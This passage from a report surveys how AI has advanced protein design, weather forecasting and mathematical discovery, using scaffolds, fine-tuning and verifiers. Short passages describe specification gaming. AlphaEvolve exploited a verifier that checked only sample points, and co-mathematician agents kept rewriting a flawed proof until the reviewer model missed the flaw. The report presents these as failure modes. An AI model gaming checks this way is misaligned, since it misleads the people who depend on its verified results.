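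Binding strength is a separate problem, because a correct structure of two molecules in contact doesn't show how tightly they bind. Nearly three-quarters of Claude's designs failed to bind, even though specialist programs had selected them. Some of the others bound strongly. The best design for a target called RBX1 bound at a concentration of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 25.7 for the previous best (lower means tighter binding). But Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive, argued that the affinities were weak for binders of this kind and that existing antibody fragments could often do the same job. Anthropic stresses that binders are not drugs, which must also be safe, stable and able to reach the right part of the body.

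Running an existing model more times helps only if someone can identify the good outputs. AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates are good at identifying accurate predictions for single proteins. Zheng used physics-based scores to choose the better of two structures from the same general-purpose agent and found the scores barely better than guessing. For new binders, laboratory tests are still the only dependable check, so the number of designs a team can afford to make and measure limits how much it can gain from running the same models for longer.

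## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters can check a prediction by waiting a few days, without the laboratory tests that protein design requires. They also have a detailed archive of weather going back decades. With these two advantages, small neural networks have overtaken the best physics-based forecasts on most standard measures since 2022. Two teams have also fine-tuned a trained model of the atmosphere for other purposes, so weather is a good field for studying how much a model's earlier training helps.

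A conventional forecast has two stages. The first, data assimilation, combines readings from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and ships with a recent short-range forecast to estimate the present state of the whole atmosphere. Forecasters call this estimate the analysis. In the second stage, a supercomputer starts from the analysis and solves the equations that govern how air, heat and moisture move. Researchers generally consider the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) system the most accurate. Its main single forecast is called HRES.

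ECMWF has also run data assimilation on old observations to reconstruct past weather hour by hour. The result, ERA5, is known as a reanalysis, and most learned weather models train on it.

### How GraphCast makes a forecast

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, replaced the second stage with a neural network. Their model, which DeepMind developed and *Science* published in 2023, describes the globe with 1,038,240 points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 numbers, such as the temperature, wind and humidity at 37 heights. The network takes the current state X and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead:

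X(t + 6h) = f(X(t), X(t − 6h))

The program then treats this prediction as the current state and applies f again. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one of Google's TPU chips. HRES needs about an hour on a supercomputer, though it works on a finer grid.

GraphCast was trained on the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017 to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and that data, at first over a single step and eventually over twelve. Training over more steps made it better at forecasting from its own earlier predictions, which contain errors.

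The network has only 36.7 million parameters and took about four weeks to train on 32 TPU v4 chips. At the chips' peak speed of 275 trillion operations a second each, that is at most about 2×10²² FLOP, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Like AlphaFold 2, the model took little compute to train but relied on a public archive that was expensive to produce.

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3 per cent of them. Most of its losses were in the stratosphere, and without the top two levels it was significantly better on 99.7 per cent of the remaining combinations. The improvements were moderate, with error about 7 to 14 per cent lower on a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns. The comparison left out rain because ERA5's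 rainfall figures have known biases.

Training on squared error rewards vague forecasts. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns and will leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one town has no error half the time and a squared error of 40² + 40² = 3,200 the other half, or 1,600 on average. A forecast of 20 metres per second for both towns always has a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800, so it scores better even though neither town will have winds of that speed.

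GraphCast's forecasts become blurrier at longer lead times. To check whether this explained its greater accuracy, the team blurred both sets of forecasts by whatever amount minimised their errors. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88 per cent of the targets, so blurring did not explain most of its advantage. But GraphCast's blurring also made hurricanes look too weak, which caused trouble when forecasters started to use the model.

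### Fine-tuning Aurora for four kinds of forecast

Microsoft's Aurora is a better test than GraphCast of whether a trained model can be reused, because GraphCast was a new model that reused established methods. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues pretrained Aurora, a network of 1.3 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of analyses, forecasts and climate simulations (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). This took about two and a half weeks on 32 A100 GPUs, roughly as much computing as GraphCast's training. They then fine-tuned copies of the network for different kinds of forecast.

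For air pollution, the fine-tuning had two stages, as *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) explains. The team first adjusted the pretrained parameters on short forecasts. For longer forecasts, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large table of parameters W fixed and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + B · A

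If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A the reverse. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

| Forecast | Data for fine-tuning | Existing system | Targets on which Aurora did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 5 days | Analyses from October 2017 to May 2022, plus a coarser reanalysis for 2003–2021 | CAMS, Europe's atmospheric chemistry model | 74% |
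| Ocean waves, 10 days | Wave and weather analyses, 2016–2021 | ECMWF's wave model | 86% |
| Cyclone tracks, 5 days | ECMWF weather analyses at 0.25° | Official forecasts from seven centres | 100% |
| Weather at 0.1°, 10 days | ECMWF analyses, 2016–2022 | HRES | 92% |

(A grid of 0.25° has points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, and one of 0.1° about 11.)

On every air pollution target, the pretrained Aurora model outperformed one trained from scratch, by 54 per cent on average. For high-resolution weather, the average improvement was 25 per cent. Both uses had only a few years of good data, and pretraining on photographs also helped models that read medical images most when scans were scarce. But Aurora's pretraining data was more closely related to its new tasks than photographs are to retinal scans, because it included the winds that carry smoke and dust.

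Some of the 54 per cent may not be transfer from weather to chemistry. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability* lists CAMS chemistry data among the pretraining datasets, and *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, also lists CAMS in Aurora's training data. If the pretraining did include chemistry, the model had already trained on the quantities it was later fine-tuned to predict.

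The table's air pollution and wave percentages include ties, and the pollution test covered only about six months. That test scored forecasts against CAMS's own later analyses, so it measures how well Aurora predicts another model's estimate of the air. CAMS remained better at ozone in the very high atmosphere and at 12-hour forecasts near the ground. For high-resolution weather, Bodnar and colleagues also used readings from more than 13,000 weather stations, and Aurora beat HRES on temperature and wind at every lead time up to ten days. This result is more convincing because the stations' readings don't come from a forecasting model.

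The cyclone result was the most surprising, since Aurora had no special training on cyclones. A short program tracked each storm by following the point of lowest pressure through Aurora's weather forecasts. The errors in these tracks were 20 per cent smaller than those in the official forecasts for the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, and 24 per cent smaller around Australia. However, Aurora made its forecasts in retrospect, whereas the agencies had to issue theirs as the storms approached.

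Each fine-tuning project took a small team four to eight weeks, compared with several years for a physics-based model. The resulting pollution forecasts used about a 50,000th as much computing as CAMS. Making the network larger helped less, improving performance during development by about 6 per cent for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a 25 per cent improvement would take a network more than 10,000 times as large. The two percentages come from different tests, so the comparison is very rough, but for a task with little data, starting from a trained model clearly helped far more than any practical increase in size would have.

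### GraphCast in the American weather service

The second test of transfer came in December 2025, when the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service, launched the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) for operational forecasting. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the system's developers fine-tuned GraphCast using NOAA's own analyses as inputs and a mixture of ERA5, ECMWF analyses and NOAA analyses as targets.

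They needed this step because GraphCast was trained on ECMWF's estimates of the atmosphere. NOAA's estimates come from a different physics model, and a network can treat that model's quirks as real weather. The adjustment needed little data. AWS, which hosts the output of an earlier experimental version, reports that NOAA fine-tuned that version on analyses from March 2021 to September 2022, about 17 months compared with GraphCast's original 39 years. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the extra training improved the model, particularly when it started from NOAA's own data. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, a 2024 paper, did the same with Canada's analyses.

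AIGFS predicts large-scale weather patterns and hurricane tracks significantly better than NOAA's physics-based model, the Global Forecast System, and CDO Magazine (2026) reports that it uses up to 99.7 per cent less computing power. However, it was weak at predicting hurricane strength. To address this, NOAA's developers added a term to the training objective that compares the forecast with the actual weather at different spatial scales. This reduces how much a model can improve its training score by smearing a storm across several places.

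NOAA also built an AI ensemble, AIGEFS, which is a set of forecasts that differ slightly so that their spread shows how uncertain the weather is. It stays useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than NOAA's physics-based ensemble. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* shows that combining the two works better than either alone, so the physics model still contributes something the network lacks. Even the combination has trouble with hurricane intensity, which insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) lists as an area for improvement.

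### The European and Google systems

ECMWF trained its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and has run it alongside the physics-based forecast since 25 February 2025. An ensemble version followed a few months later. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that builds some physical limits into the network, such as a rule that rainfall can't be negative. In May 2026, ECMWF launched a second version of both models and stopped its experimental runs of outside models, including GraphCast and Aurora.

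ECMWF has since extended the approach to forecasts six weeks ahead. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes an experimental model that uses the ensemble's design and training method but predicts a day at a time instead of six hours. A six-week forecast therefore takes 42 steps instead of 168, so errors have fewer chances to build up. The model matches the skill of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth. It also predicts the cloud and storm activity of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical weather, about eight days further ahead.

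Google's later WeatherNext models changed the training objective so that blurring no longer pays. They produce ensembles, and training minimises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ · average of |x − x′|

Here x and x′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, and y is what happened. The first term raises the score for errors, and the second lowers it for spread. In the two-town example, if every member predicts 20 metres per second for both towns, the ensemble scores 20 per town. If half the members predict the full storm at one town and half at the other, the score is 20 − 10 = 10 per town, which is better. The second ensemble also contains only storms that could happen.

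Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model trained on global weather data, to which Google added records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Its three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent for cyclones from 2023 and 2024 were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google calculates that this improvement would have taken about a decade at the previous pace. The model used a 28-kilometre grid, although meteorologists had thought that good intensity forecasts required a much finer one. Its developers say they don't fully understand why it works.

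The US National Hurricane Center, part of NOAA, began using AI models in June 2025. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, says Google's model is one of the best-performing guides to a storm's track and intensity. He adds that models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists still have to decide which to trust.

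WeatherNext 3, released in August 2026, produces a new forecast every hour. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that it improves substantially on the previous model's general and cyclone forecasts. Diario TI's *Google presenta WeatherNext 3, un modelo de predicción meteorológica* reports that in Google's own tests, its rain forecasts had errors up to 50 per cent lower than those of physics-based models. Those figures still need outside confirmation. Britain's Met Office has begun testing the model but, in *Exploring future forecasting*, describes AI as a complement to physics-based forecasting.

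### What the networks still take from physics

All the operational models above learned mainly from analyses that physics-based systems had produced, and they need a new analysis to start each forecast. Lam and colleagues said that GraphCast should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional methods, because it depends on them for its data.

When ECMWF introduced a new version of its physics-based system, this dependence caused AIFS to predict patches of rain far from any real weather. ECMWF (2026) traced the fault to a change in the soil moisture values that AIFS received as input. Because rain makes soil wet, the two occur together in the training data, and the network had partly learned to predict rain from wet soil. ECMWF corrected the values and retrained AIFS to give soil moisture less weight, which also improved its scores slightly.

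The next upgrade, in May 2026, also required retraining, for which ECMWF used data from a prototype of the new physics-based system. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that this helped, but that the new AIFS ensemble still did worse in the Arctic than its predecessor had with the older analyses. A learned forecasting model therefore needs maintenance whenever the system that supplies its input data changes, even if the atmosphere behaves as before.

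Some of the dependence may be temporary. WeatherNext 3 uses satellite images about an hour old, while the latest analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old. It also learns temperature and humidity near the ground directly from weather stations. But it still needs ECMWF's analysis as a starting point. Stations are rare in places like the Andes and the Himalayas, and the model made large systematic errors there until its developers filled the gaps with values from ERA5 and HRES.

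ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a version of AIFS trained only on observations. It processes the latest 30 hours of readings in sequence to estimate the state of the atmosphere, then forecasts from that estimate, with no analysis at either stage. It has run in real time since 2026, but as a prototype that uses only some of the available observations.

### Record-breaking weather

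A network trained on past weather may fail in unprecedented conditions. The equations in a physics-based model still apply at temperatures outside the historical record, but a network has no examples of such temperatures to learn from.

Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on extreme heat, defined as the top 2 per cent of temperatures for the place and time of year. GraphCast predicted it better than HRES five and ten days ahead, but not 12 hours ahead. The results were similar for the top 0.5 per cent. These results are reassuring about ordinary heatwaves, but even the rarest of these events had many counterparts in the training data, so the test doesn't show how well GraphCast would predict a temperature several degrees above the record.

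AI models have had mixed results on individual storms. Aurora predicted the sudden rise in wind speed in Storm Ciarán, which brought England its lowest recorded November pressure in 2023, but GraphCast and two other networks missed the rise. In 2025, Google's cyclone model helped the National Hurricane Center predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before it struck Jamaica. Developers publicise their successes, so such cases can't show how often the models fail. A September 2026 report by FedScoop, *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction*, still describes AI forecasting as potentially limited in extreme weather.

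More inference compute can help with rare events within a model's abilities. Google increased its cyclone ensemble from 50 forecasts in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. If a model assigns a dangerous outcome a 1-in-200 chance, an ensemble of 50 will contain no example of it 78 per cent of the time (0.995⁵⁰). With 1,000 members, the figure falls below 1 per cent. Each forecast takes less than a minute on one chip, so the larger ensemble needs at most about 17 chip-hours. But if the model wrongly assigns zero probability to an event, running it more often won't help.

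### Whether the gains are levelling off

Google's models were still improving quickly in 2026. Google's *WeatherNext 2* reports that the model beat its predecessor on 99.9 per cent of variables and lead times, although that figure doesn't measure the size of the improvement. WeatherNext 3 then improved on WeatherNext 2. ECMWF's recent record is less impressive. The second version of AIFS produces more realistic air circulation, but ECMWF found that this did not directly improve its scores, which fell in some areas.

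The physics-based models that compete with neural networks are also improving. ECMWF reports that one upgrade to its ensemble reduced the number of large errors in temperature and wind by about 10 per cent in the northern middle and high latitudes. Better physics-based systems also produce better analyses that the networks can train on.

Some of Google's latest gain may come from the model's larger size. Judging by width and depth, the central part of WeatherNext 3 has about 2.4 times as many parameters as that of WeatherNext 2. The developers also added satellite images, station readings and twenty more years of ERA5, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. Some of the new abilities clearly came from the data, because a larger network without satellite images would still have had to wait for the next analysis.

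New weather also adds to the archive every year. When Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on data up to the end of 2020 instead of 2017, its forecasts for 2021 improved. An agency can keep retraining a model of the same size as new data arrives, though three more years of data will help less as the archive grows.

The atmosphere is chaotic, which limits how far ahead individual days can be forecast. Snell notes that most of the information in its starting state is lost after about two weeks. Beyond that, forecasters depend on slower influences such as the ocean, and can say only whether a week is likely to be warmer or wetter than usual. Better starting data might extend the useful range somewhat, but no amount of training will produce a reliable forecast for a particular afternoon two months away.

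## Mathematical discovery with an unchanged language model

Mathematicians have no archive of measurements like the one weather forecasters use to train networks, but a computer can check many candidate answers exactly and with very little computation. Since 2023, researchers have used such checks to get new results from language models without training them further. The model writes short programs, and a verifier scores their output. The surrounding software, called a scaffold, then puts the best programs into the next prompt, and the process repeats thousands or millions of times.

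### A record cap set from a trivial program

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, was an early success. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) describes how it set a record on the cap set problem, a well-known open question in combinatorics.

The card game Set gives a small example of the problem. Each of its 81 cards has four features, and each feature takes one of three values. Three cards form a "set" if, on each feature, their values are all the same or all different. The largest group of cards that contains no set has 20 cards. The general problem is to find the size of the largest such group when there are n features. Mathematicians write each card as a point with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and call a group of points with no set a cap set. They know the largest possible size only up to n =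 6. For n = 8, there are 6,561 points and far too many groups of them to check one by one.

FunSearch searches for a program that builds a cap set, rather than for the points themselves. The researchers wrote most of that program. It gives every point a priority, then goes through the points in order of priority, adding each one unless it would complete a set with two points already chosen. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. The verifier runs the program, checks that the result is a cap set and counts its points.

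The first priority function returned 0.0 for every point, so the program considered the points in the order they were listed. If that was numerical order, the result for n = 8 was the 256 points that use only two of the three digits. The best cap set known at the time had 496 points.

In each round, the scaffold picked two earlier functions from its database, favouring high scores and short code. It labelled the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, then added a heading for version 2, and the model wrote the code under it. The verifier discarded functions that crashed, ran too long or gave an invalid set, and the scaffold stored the rest. To keep the search from settling on one idea too early, the scaffold ran several separate populations of functions. From time to time, it deleted the functions in the worse half of these populations and restarted those populations with copies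 of good functions from the others.

After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch had a function that produced a cap set of 512 points. The model was Codey, a publicly available version of Google's PaLM 2 fine-tuned on code, and nobody trained it on the cap set problem. Because the answer is a readable program, the researchers could also study how it worked. In a related search, they noticed that the best function treated the coordinates very symmetrically. They used that symmetry to guide a further search, which led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow.

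### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The system combines two general-purpose models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many ideas quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewrites | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
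| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Benefit from a larger model | None | Yes |

Its best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 49. Such methods all have the same form. They compute R products

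mᵣ = (weighted sum of the entries of A) × (weighted sum of the entries of B)

and then obtain every entry of the answer by adding and subtracting these products. The problem is to find weights that make this work with the smallest possible R.

AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searches for the weights by gradual adjustment. Over 15 successful changes, it rewrote how the program chose starting values, adjusted them and measured error. The verifier rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so a solution had to be exact. The evolved program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years for methods that also work on larger matrices of complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the new method saves about 10 per cent of the multiplications, since (48/49)⁵ is about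 0.90. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known method for 13 other matrix sizes.

Novikov and colleagues then tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Many of the answers it matched may already be the best possible. The improvements were often small. In 11 dimensions, it fitted 593 equal balls around a central ball, up from the previous record of 592. On a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets, it lowered the best upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

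Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which shortened training overall by 1 per cent. This result matters if scaling stops, because an unchanged model made its successors faster to train. But the gain is tiny compared with recent growth in training compute, which Epoch AI estimated at four to five times a year up to 2024, or about 1 per cent every two or three days.

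### The model's share and the search's share

To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time. On the matrix problem, results got worse when a single small model replaced the mixture, when the scaffold kept sending the model the original program instead of the best ones so far, when the prompt contained no background on the problem, and when the model could rewrite only one function. On the problem of fitting balls around a central one, the team tested only the reuse of the best programs and the background, and both helped. These results are averages over three runs, and they don't separate the model's contribution from the search's. There may be no meaningful way to separate them, because the search can only choose among the ideas the model produces.

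In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. On one fairly easy problem, the researchers compared a strong model with a much smaller one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The small model needed about twice as many calls but was still much cheaper overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions.

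Running more searches in parallel found good answers sooner but took more calls to the model in total. Using only the strongest model sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a weaker one, perhaps because the weaker model's ideas were more varied.

An old model with a longer search can replace a better model on easy problems, but apparently not on hard ones, at least at the budgets tried. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* says that the default model in the commercial version changes as new Gemini models come out. If Google stopped releasing new models, AlphaEvolve would still work, but it would lose this source of improvement.

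The method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also reports that models anyone can download gave good results for their cost. However, the CodeEvolve team had the advantage of knowing from AlphaEvolve's results which scores were possible.

Georgiev and colleagues found that this knowledge can matter a great deal. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points. In such a set, every point of the plane has a line through it that lies within the set, except perhaps at the point itself. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how, and it soon found such constructions. For q = 10,201, ignoring constants, this raises the number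 of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million.

### What the method needs

The verifier has to use little compute, because the search runs it thousands of times. It also has to be exact, because the search will exploit any mistake. Georgiev and colleagues saw that when a verifier tested a condition at a limited number of points, AlphaEvolve found answers that met the condition at those points but not between them.

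The score also has to improve as an answer gets closer to correct. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. A count of touching pairs is the same whether the remaining pairs nearly touch or are far apart. The search was faster and more successful when the researchers used a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

Finally, somebody has to put the problem into a form that a program can search. This usually took Georgiev and colleagues a few hours, but they knew both the mathematics and the tool. Experts in the problem always got much better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. People therefore still have a lot of work to do when the model is frozen, and they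 can get better at it.

Few mathematical problems meet all these conditions. A search can find a large cap set, but it can't prove that no larger one exists. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### A scaffold without an exact verifier

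Google's AI co-mathematician attempts a wider range of problems. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI co-mathematician* as a scaffold around standard Gemini models, with no special training. A coordinating agent discusses the question with a mathematician and divides the work among other agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Further agents review the results and send them back for correction. These reviewers are also language models, so they can be wrong.

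This leads to two kinds of failure. Sometimes an agent can't repair a flawed argument and keeps rewriting it until the reviewer no longer notices the flaw. At other times, the agents never agree, and the argument gets worse with every revision. AlphaEvolve's verifier avoids both problems because it runs the program instead of judging an argument.

Zheng and colleagues had Epoch AI test the system on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. About thirty mathematicians went to Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems for the set. One of them recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the aim was to write problems a professional would work on or give to an advanced postdoctoral researcher. Epoch AI's staff entered the questions, and the developers never saw them. The system had up to 48 hours for each problem.

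The system solved 23 of the 48 non-public problems (48 per cent). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is mainly built on, had solved nine (19 per cent). The scaffold therefore raised the total by 14 problems, or 29 percentage points, without any new training. Three of the 23 had not been solved by any system tested before.

Organisation explains only part of this large gain. Epoch AI normally limits how much text a model can generate per problem, but this test had no limit. The agents could also use Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer. Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple scaffold and the same amount of inference compute would show how much the reviewers and parallel lines of work contributed, but nobody has done this.

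Rerunning the model brings a smaller gain. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight different problems across both, so the second run raised the score from 13 to 17 per cent.

### What newer models added

By September 2026, newer models had nearly completed the benchmark, but its problems had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a new version, released on 12 June, corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, notes that all the models scored higher on the new version while their ranking stayed much the same, which suggests that correct answers had been marked wrong because of the old errors.

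| System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Old | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Old | 38% |
| AI co-mathematician, mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Old | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | about 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The last figure comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and probably means 40 problems out of 41.

By a rough calculation, correcting for the errors could raise the scaffold's gain from the original 29 points to as much as 48. The lower figure assumes that the errors made no difference. The higher one assumes that all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 in the test and that no system could score on any of them. That would leave 29 sound problems, of which the AI co-mathematician solved 23 (79 per cent) and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine (31 per cent). On the same assumptions, GPT-6 Astra scored 67 to 79 points above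 Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model therefore brought a bigger improvement than the scaffold in either case, even though its near-maximum score left little room for a larger gain.

Not all of that gain is due to scaling. The two models come from different companies, and much of GPT-6 Astra's ability may come from better methods or reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* also discloses that OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of those 28 problems and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld.

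Switching to a different model can also provide much of the gain from a scaffold. GPT-5.4 Pro, which was about as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19 points higher in Epoch AI's tests, about two-thirds of what Google's scaffold had added.

Epoch AI's *AI in math* finds that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. Only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Stronger models appeared during those months, so the increase is weak evidence of how much use would have grown with the old ones.

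### The cost of solving an Erdős problem

A benchmark with known answers can't show whether a model can discover anything, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty, and a human who settled one could expect to publish in a leading journal.

The verifier is Lean, a programming language for proofs. A model has to write a complete proof or disproof of a conjecture, and Lean checks every step. This approach applies to far more of mathematics than a search for objects like cap sets, since most open problems require proving a general statement. But Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, with no score to guide a search towards a better one. Writing a proof in Lean can also be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)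 describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

Five models tried each conjecture once, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The run cost about $20,000 at that budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take, but it excludes the cost of training the model.

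The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the scaffold. It solved five of the 68 in all.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

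All these attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The first run produced three solutions for about $37,000, counting Problem 1, which Astra solved at $405, over the official limit. Astra's prices were not yet public during that run, so the software used a cheaper model's prices, and unsuccessful attempts actually continued to about $550. If the total includes the first run, the other $180,000 or so produced only two more solutions, at about $90,000 each. Returns seem to have fallen quickly, although the later attempts were not a controlled experiment and some went to problems that Astra had already solved.

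The table suggests why. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a single attempt has a one in three chance of solving a problem, three attempts raise the chance to 70 per cent, but if it has a one in a thousand chance, three attempts raise it only to 0.3 per cent. Problems 74 and 126 hardly needed a second attempt, while 548 and 571 were the kind for which repetition helps. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after a combined 172 attempts. A hundred more attempts might solve some of them, but the search would be inefficient because each attempt starts afresh, with no earlier score to improve on.

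Most of the next solutions came from elsewhere. Epoch AI's running list of results, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) attributes the proofs to a model newer than Astra's public version. Epoch AI lists no costs for these solutions, so they could be the result of a better model, a much larger search or both.

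## Better programs around the same model

Few tasks outside mathematics have a verifier that is as exact and uses as little compute as those that check cap sets or Lean proofs. Scaffolds have still raised frozen models' scores on programming problems, visual puzzles and unfamiliar games. Some of the gains were large, and a few scaffolds also made the model cheaper to run, but newer models often matched the gains within months.

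### What the program adds

On its own, a language model can't open a file or run a program, and it keeps no memory of earlier requests. A scaffold is a program that turns the model into an agent by running a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of commands for using tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. It then carries out whichever command the model writes, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating these steps until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

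On a long task, the text outgrows the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. The scaffold then has to manage the model's memory, for example by deleting the oldest text, replacing it with a summary or letting the model keep notes in a file. It can also ask the model for a plan before the first step, or hand parts of the task to separate copies of the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the scaffold also controls the form of the input, so the same game screen might reach the model as an image, a grid of symbols or a list of changes.

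Other scaffolds collect several answers and choose one, most simply by voting. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model has a chance p of being right on each independent attempt. The majority of three attempts is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If the model has a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, voting raises that chance to 65 per cent, but it lowers a 40 per cent chance to 35 per cent. Voting therefore helps with questions the model usually gets right and hurts with the rest. Self-checking, in which the model reviews its own answers, can pick out a right answer even when most of the answers are wrong, but a model that misunderstood the question may misunderstand it again when checking.

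### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a coding test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with compute C and add an enhancement, such as a scaffold. Then estimate the compute C′ that a plain model of the same family would need to do equally well:

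compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

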